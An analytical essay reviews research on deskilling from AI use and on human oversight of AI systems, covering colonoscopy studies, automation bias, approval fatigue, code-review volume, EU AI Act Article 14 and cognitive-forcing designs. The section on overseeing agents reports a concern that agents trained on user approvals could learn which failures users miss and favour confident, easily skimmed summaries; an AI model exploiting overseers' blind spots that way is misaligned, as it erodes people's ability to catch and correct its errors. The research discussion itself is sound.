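People who already have a skill might lose it if they rely on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

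In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

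This study is observational, so it supports a causal claim much less well than the trials with students and programmers. After the system arrived, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without it, but by then every doctor had been exposed to AI. The evidence for deskilling therefore comes from comparing the periods before and after the system arrived, and other things changed between them.

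One was the patients' median age, which fell from 62 to 59. Adenomas are more common in older people, but age alone cannot explain the result. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to produce a 6-point drop in the detection rate. The decline also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

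The increased workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which might partly be because their starting rates were high by chance.

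Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. If so, they still had the skill but failed to use it. This would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse, perhaps by showing doctors their own unaided results every month.

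The study also shows how a tool can look better when people's unaided performance falls. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than their unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their unaided rate before AI arrived, although chance could explain the second difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in the comparison arm were already used to working with it.

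A longer study did not find a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had an AI system, and the analysis covered 4,712 examinations of similar patients with and without it. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

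*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, overstates the findings of Okumura and colleagues by calling them the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. Doctors normally improve over three years, and the study had no group that never used AI, so its doctors might have improved more without it. The study also excluded examinations by novices, who have the most left to learn, and the editorial notes that developers of the system were on the research team. Still, the study followed doctors about twelve times as long as the Polish study did, and a rapid, lasting loss of skill should have been visible in its results. The colonoscopy evidence therefore gives reason to monitor doctors' unaided work but does not establish that AI has made them less able.

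### Surveys and brain recordings

Two widely reported studies of office work and essay writing provide weaker evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI. Many said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used it. According to the summary of this pattern in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur et al., 2025), people may disengage from critical thinking when they have little confidence in themselves or a lot of confidence in the AI.

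The survey cannot show that AI caused this, since people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little critical thought. It also relies on people's impressions of their own effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 software developers responded to small vibrations while they tried to understand code. Slower responses indicate that a task is taking up more of a person's attention. With AI, the responses were 11.2% slower, yet participants rated the task about as difficult as without it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the effort people report may not match the effort they make. Even if people do think less hard about a task when they use AI, that does not show that they become less able to think hard later.

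In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge, but 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they work out an unfamiliar task themselves before delegating it. Shen and Tamkin's recordings show less careful behaviour. A third of the programmers they classified handed all the coding to AI, either immediately or after a few questions. The situations differ because those programmers were told to work fast, though many people face the same pressure in their jobs.

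In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain areas rises and falls together. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as initial evidence that using AI measurably harms cognition.

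Researchers have no accepted way to infer writing ability from brain connectivity, and we would expect someone who edits a machine's sentences to show different brain activity from someone who writes their own. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided. The comparison group had already written three essays without help, so they had an advantage from practice whether or not ChatGPT had harmed anyone. The more informative result is that after the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just submitted, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This agrees with the finding by Balepur and colleagues that people remember less of work that a machine did for them, but it does not show that they write worse.

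### When everyone learns less

A person who stops learning may also deprive other people of knowledge. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) develop this idea in an economic model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for instance, needs to know both medicine and her patient. Each kind makes the other more valuable.

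People have to make an effort to learn about their own case, and in doing so they add a little to general knowledge, perhaps by publishing an unusual finding or answering a question on a forum. They don't count this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make. AI gives good advice about the particular case, so it replaces the effort, but in the model it doesn't replace the contribution to general knowledge.

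A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, which starts at 100 and loses 10% of its value each year as it goes out of date. If everyone learns, they add 10 units a year and K stays at 100. Learning costs a person 30 units of effort and gives her a full understanding of her case. If she relies on AI, she pays nothing but gets only a share a of that understanding. Then

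$$\text{value of learning} = K - 30, \qquad \text{value of relying on AI} = aK$$

When a is 0.5, learning is worth 70 and relying on AI is worth 50, so everyone learns. When a rises to 0.8, they rely on AI instead.

| Year | General knowledge | Value of learning | Value of relying on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| 3 | 81 | 51 | 65 |
| 10 | 39 | 9 | 31 |

Everyone gains at first, but by the third year everyone is worse off than when the AI was less accurate and people still learned. No individual has a reason to start learning again on her own, because her effort would hardly change the stock of general knowledge and following the AI's advice is still the better choice for her. The tipping point in this example is an accuracy of 0.7.

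The full model similarly predicts that general knowledge eventually collapses if people's effort responds strongly enough to better AI and the AI passes a certain level of accuracy. Society may therefore be best off with AI of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, because each person's effort then adds more to general knowledge.

The prediction depends on two assumptions. One is that AI does not add to general knowledge. If AI systems supplied the missing 10 units a year in the example, K would stay at 100 and people could rely on them without making anyone worse off. The other is that people largely stop learning when advice is good. There is some evidence against this. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 21 of 25 AI users asked for at least one explanation, even though the assistant would have written the whole solution and they had been told to hurry. But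 unlike most workers, they expected a quiz.

Some evidence suggests that the by-product is shrinking, at least among programmers. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* reported that with AI they search forums less and talk problems through with peers less, and both activities spread knowledge between programmers. But a programmer who reads forums less may still write on them, and the model has not been tested against data on what people contribute.

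### The argument from earlier tools

People have handed skills to tools for thousands of years. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Perhaps it did, but few of us would give up writing to get better memories. Losing a skill may do no harm if the tool does the job and frees people for something better. Tankelevitch and colleagues similarly ask when "laziness" becomes a sensible reallocation of effort.

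The argument works well for skills like long division or remembering telephone numbers. An adult loses little by letting them fade, because the tool is cheap and reliable, and anyone who needs the skill again can relearn it or borrow a phone. The argument is weaker when the tool is sometimes missing or wrong, when the skill helps people learn another skill, or when losing it harms people other than the user, as in the model of knowledge collapse.

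How often AI must be available to make up for lost skill depends on how much it adds and how much skill is lost. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 points. If AI did reduce unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, and using it adds 8.1 points to the lower figure, the rate with AI would be 30.5%. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall than before only if they used AI in more than about 74% of examinations, so a hospital that used it every other day would find fewer. In the Polish centres, the rate with AI was only 25.3%, so on those figures even constant use would not make up for the decline.

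The argument is weakest for beginners. As with Guest's example of the calculator, a skill that an expert can safely neglect may be one that a novice needs to become an expert. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study of students debugging machine-learning code. Students who already understood the problem asked the AI specific, planned questions and performed better, while the others asked vague questions and followed its unproductive suggestions. The students with the most reason to rely on AI were thus the least able to use it well. Telling people to learn to use the tool instead is poor advice if using it requires the skill it replaces.

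No one can be sure in advance which skills will become unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin expect low-level code writing, such as remembering the syntax of functions, to become less important as AI coding tools spread. That expectation is reasonable in 2026 but would have seemed odd in 2016. Debugging may also become less important if AI systems become reliable enough to check their own work. Until then, people still need the skills in which Shen and Tamkin measured a loss, including to supervise AI.

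### Research, products and users

Even if relying on AI weakens some skills, researchers' priorities are not necessarily to blame. In the Turkish trial, the ordinary chatbot and the tutor both ran on GPT-4, and different instructions and some help from teachers were enough to remove most of the harm. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring, similarly suggests that the value of AI in education may depend less on the model than on how teaching is organized around it. A company that sells students a chatbot that gives them answers could have sold them a tutor without any change in AI research. Turning the extra practice into better test results is harder, and a lack of research is a more plausible explanation for that failure.

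Users share some of the responsibility. The students who used Balepur and colleagues' coding agent said they understood less but still preferred agents because they are quick and easy to use. A company that gave its customers what they liked would probably build such an agent even if researchers had never published a benchmark. But people can only hand over work that a machine can do. Balepur and colleagues observe that researchers often equate progress with completed tasks, and each gain on that measure lets users skip more practice. More balanced research would still have made agents more capable, though it might also have led them to explain more.

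Any deskilling from AI in colonoscopy would be hard to blame on a bias towards solo performance. Developers built these systems to help doctors, and researchers tested doctors and AI together in randomised trials, as critics of solo benchmarks recommend. But those trials could not have detected a loss of unaided skill, because they did not measure how well the same doctors performed alone before and after using AI. A field could therefore switch entirely from solo benchmarks to joint ones and still miss deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2024 and found guidelines and reviews that warned of deskilling from AI in colonoscopy, but no original study that had looked for it.

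## What does this do to human oversight?

If a doctor gets worse at finding growths on her own, she probably also gets worse at noticing the ones an AI system misses. Human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, stop or overrule it, depends on such skills and on close attention. Engineers ran into this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models existed.

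### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But they can only automate what they know how to automate, so they leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including emergencies.

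The operator then has to handle those emergencies with skills he no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with a few well-timed actions. After months of watching a computer do this, he may overcorrect and make the output swing back and forth, and he will find it hard to tell whether he or the fault caused the swings. His knowledge of the process also fades without use. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't.

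Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

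A deeper problem is that the operator must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than he does. He can't follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, and he has little basis for doing so if human judgement wasn't good enough to run the plant. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training.

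Not all of this applies to AI agents. The user of a coding agent can usually pause it and spend an hour reading, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft. Timing and sudden takeover are therefore less serious problems for much office work. But supervisors' knowledge still fades, their attention still wanders, and they still have difficulty checking a machine that is better than they are.

### Out of the loop

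Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with complex systems, examined what happens when automation fails. Her central concept is situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of a system. When a machine takes over a task, people watch it instead of doing the task themselves. They process information more passively, get different feedback and may trust the machine too much. When it fails, they first have to work out what is going on. Endsley calls this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In an experiment with a navigation task, people took longer to decide after an expert system failed, and the delays were associated with lower situation awareness.

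Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that people with more automation did better while it worked and worse after it failed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the rank correlation of automation with routine performance was +0.51, with performance after failure −0.34, and with situation awareness −0.29. The drawbacks were most likely to appear once a machine chose actions, as AI agents do, rather than only analysing information.

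These were mostly laboratory experiments, and it is disputed whether the effect holds in real workplaces. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested professional crews in a nuclear plant simulator in 2019 and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment made a valve fail, not the system that assisted the crews. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These are good reasons to discount the null result, but they don't show that the effect occurs in real workplaces, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory experiments like these can be used to predict how people will perform in a complex system.

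One proposed remedy is to automate less so that the operator stays involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls the evidence from the few systematic comparisons somewhat mixed.

Worse oversight also doesn't always mean more harm. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches 40% of them, so 30 get through. A better machine makes 20 errors, but the supervisor has become complacent and catches only 10%, so 18 get through. That means less harm unless the remaining errors are much more serious. If each does twice as much damage as before, the 18 do as much harm as 36 of the old errors, which is more than the original 30. The argument from automation is therefore strongest where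 failures are rare and very harmful.

### Accepting a wrong answer

A machine can also keep running but give bad advice. The tendency to accept such advice is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested it with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the right category.

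| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The difference between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably improved accuracy. An AI system in a hospital should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, though radiologists might then be even less watchful.

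*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, which did compare its 223 healthcare professionals with a baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong recommendation. This is bad for oversight because people most need a second opinion on output that is hard to check.

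Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial in which some doctors received AI advice containing errors and others received error-free AI advice. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with advice containing errors. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show that doctors would have done better without it. The trial does show that trained doctors still follow some bad advice.

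Average performance can hide this failure. As with the verifiability measure for coding agents, a doctor who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system will score well without catching any of its errors. A test of oversight therefore has to count the errors people catch.

### Overseeing AI agents

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and that new ones are needed, because people find it hard to understand AI systems and see their limits. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and add that oversight may get worse the longer people do it.

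The argument starts with a user who wants an agent to finish her task and is also supposed to supervise it. The agent plans, uses tools and exchanges messages with other programs faster than she can read the record, and it keeps asking for permission. To cope, she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow the plan it showed her or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also gets less practice at the underlying work, so she becomes less able to recognise mistakes.

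The last part of the argument is that training could make the next agent harder to oversee, even if no developer intends it. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures its users tend to miss.

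The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| People watch reliable machines less closely | Experiments with older automation |
| Users miss errors in an agent's work | Short experiments with agents |
| Repeated requests for approval wear users down | Users' own reports and research on medical alerts |
| Using AI erodes the skills needed to check it | Trials with learners and disputed evidence from doctors |
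| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | No direct test, but related findings on flattering chatbots |

The second step has the best direct support. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that produced no warning. The researchers recorded what participants looked at, what they did, and how confident they felt. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. In a smaller earlier study, 12 users had accepted plausible output without evaluating it properly, and recognised this only in retrospect.

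Silent defects are a problem for any system that relies on users to decide when to look more closely, because the result looks like success and nothing prompts them to investigate, as a visible failure would. The participants who ran generic checks were making some effort, so telling people to be more careful would not have been enough. They also needed to know what kind of mistake to look for.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When shown the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Oversight can therefore remain difficult even when an interface is designed to support it.

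Neither experiment followed the same people over months, so neither can show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Participants might have missed just as many errors on the first day they used an agent. Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", is based on these results combined with the trials of skill loss. To test it directly, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work and see whether the same supervisors caught fewer after a year, compared with similar people who had kept doing the work themselves.

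The feedback loop through training is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It depends on how developers train their agents. An agent rewarded only by automatic tests learns nothing from a tired user's approval, so leaving people out of training offers some protection against this loop, whatever its other drawbacks. The concern applies more to companies that train agents on what customers accept. It is plausible because research on chatbots has found that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily.

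Watching professionals work gives a less bleak picture than the experiments do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers start supervising a coding agent while they configure it and plan the task, and continue to verify its work afterwards. A developer who limits an agent to a copy of her files prevents some serious damage without having to spot any errors. An experiment that only tests whether people can find faults in finished output would not measure this kind of oversight.

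### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They correctly point out that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts in many steps, which the user has to follow as they happen. They also cite self-reports and the recordings of brain activity during essay writing, but these are weak evidence that people cannot adapt. Finally, they argue that agents may improve faster than people can learn their failure modes. This is plausible, since a supervisor who has learned the typical mistakes of one model may face a new one a few months later. This argument would be weaker if new models made the same kinds of mistakes, only fewer.

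Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records can help, but reject the objection that these tools will solve the problem. They argue that people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. They also want employers to rotate staff, enforce breaks and stop rewarding supervisors for volume. The evidence on automation bias supports their argument about explanations, but whether rotation and breaks would help people who supervise AI agents is mostly untested.

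The most far-reaching objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. But oversight could be required and still be a waste of effort. Their more convincing argument is that developers can't rely on users' preferences to build such systems, since users often prefer the confident, agreeable answers that make them less critical. A developer who claims that an agent no longer needs supervision would also need evidence, and someone competent would have to assess it.

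### More work than people can review

Even an alert expert can review only a limited amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

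By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
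| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number that no person reviewed grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers could give careful attention to only a fixed number of pull requests and approved the rest.

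He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers worked well, or the company reserved human attention for the changes that needed it. But developers only reverse a change when they notice a problem, and these measures miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which is unusually enthusiastic about AI, and people weren't randomly assigned to use the tools.

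OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. So people were still contributing a good deal to long tasks. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often an agent needed help and didn't get it.

Requests for permission take up attention in smaller amounts. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving requests stop reading them closely. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request is harmful. A user who approves everything without reading is right 99.5% of the time and loses no time. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take her an hour and 40 minutes a day, and she might still miss the harmful one.

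A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, since the agent may be right nearly every time. Stronger evidence of fatigue would be users spending less and less time on each request, or approving planted errors. In medicine, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to act on computer reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Those clinicians ignored reminders, whereas an agent's user clicks "approve", but either response can become a habit when it usually does no harm.

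### What the law expects of overseers

European law assumes that people can do this job if the system allows it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
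- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

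These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that builds personal websites would normally fall outside Article 14.

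Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight such policies require. Worse, the presence of an overseer can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the person who failed to catch them. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

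The experiments on automation bias support much of this. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it. The Article also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch. But it places the main duty on the provider and requires oversight to be effective. Regulators could interpret this to mean that a provider must test real overseers on cases with known errors, which would answer part of Green's criticism. If they accept a manual and a stop button instead, his criticism will apply in full.

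People may also be useful overseers even if they miss most errors. A rejected applicant can appeal to an employee who has the power to reverse the decision. The applicant knows facts that the system lacks, so together they may correct a mistake that the employee would not have found alone. Green's argument is strongest against rules that rely on an overseer to spot errors unprompted.

### Can AI do the checking?

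If people cannot read everything, AI systems might read it for them. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by training a model to criticize computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

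AI also finds faults in scientific papers that human reviewers miss. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in Nature's family of journals. They judged that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But AI reviewers repeated each other more than people did, with a 20.9% overlap in specific criticisms, compared with 3.4% between human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's criticisms.

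Overlap matters because a second reviewer is only useful if it catches what the first one missed. If three reviewers each miss 40% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they have identical blind spots, they will still miss 40%, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Real reviewers fall between these two cases. Some overlap is harmless, because good reviewers should agree about an obvious fault, but the scientists' results suggest that replacing a human panel with three AI reviewers would lose many valid points of view.

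Authors and reviewers at AAAI, a large AI conference, had a similar impression of a pilot scheme that added AI reviews to human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are opinions and don't measure how many faults either kind of reviewer found.

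AI checking therefore seems to work best as an addition to human checking. The company that He and colleagues studied used it partly as a replacement, which may be the only practical option once the volume of work triples. This raises the same problem as Bainbridge's broken alarm, because someone has to find out whether the automated reviewer still works. That person can plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, or carefully examine a random sample of changes instead of reading every one.

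People also have to judge some things that a checker cannot settle by itself. A second AI system may confirm that code passes every test, but the client has to decide whether the program does what she wanted. When two systems disagree, someone has to decide which to believe or where to look for more evidence. Someone also has to be willing and able to stop a system that performs well on its tests but does damage that the tests do not measure. Deciding when to stop it may require more knowledge of the people affected than of the technology.

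Sampling still requires skill in the work itself. If one change in 20 contains a serious fault, a reviewer who recognises every fault she sees needs to read a random sample of 59 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she has lost practice and recognises only half of the faults, she needs to read 119 for the same chance. If she no longer recognises that kind of fault at all, she won't find one however many changes she reads.

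## Do systems designed to support thinking do better?

People who rely on AI miss errors and lose practice, but neglecting augmentation has done little harm if more work on it would not have produced better tools. Some researchers have built systems specifically to make people think, teach them something, or divide work sensibly between a person and a machine. Tests of these systems are the most direct evidence of what the rest of the field may be missing.

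### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to counter automation bias, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Doctors used similar techniques before AI, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One design asked participants for their own answer before showing the AI's suggestion, then let them change it. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately,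 or had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its suggestion immediately did slightly worse than if they had picked at random from the ten or so ingredients. With forcing, the success rate on these meals more than tripled, but it was still far below that of people without AI. Across all meals, forcing made no real difference.

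The table suggests why. If the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, people must have been right on about 72% of the other meals with explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. For an AI system with error rate e, the overall gain in points is

$$19e - 5(1-e)$$

At an error rate of 25%, this is only about 1 point. If the two effects stayed the same size, forcing would reduce average accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the drop would be nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but it shows how a design that helps people with a weak model could make them less accurate with a strong one. Forcing might still be worth using with a strong model if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

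*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the plans that AI tools now often show before a long task. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

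Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but no group differed significantly from the control group on this measure. The only significant difference was between the two kinds of question. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, found that people asked about assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. These results are too inconsistent to justify adding such questions to a product.

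Users' opinions don't reliably show which designs work either. Ghosh's participants rated the two exercises combined as the most helpful, but the combination didn't measurably improve their judgement. AHRQ PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) summarises a randomised trial without AI in which doctors believed that a debiasing exercise worked, but it didn't improve their diagnoses. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction, although people rated their wish to use the system only slightly lower with forcing (3.62 on a five-point scale) than with explanations (3.78), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

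The benefits may also depend on how much someone enjoys thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. Among people who scored high on this trait, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, so whether the benefits are unequal depends on the measure.

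People may simply check an answer when the effort seems worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats cognitive forcing as a way of changing how much effort thinking takes. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. This suggests designers should make checking easier instead of making acceptance harder. In one example from *AI Watchdog*, a system breaks a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users can edit, which made the results easier to verify and correct.

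### Giving each case to the right partner

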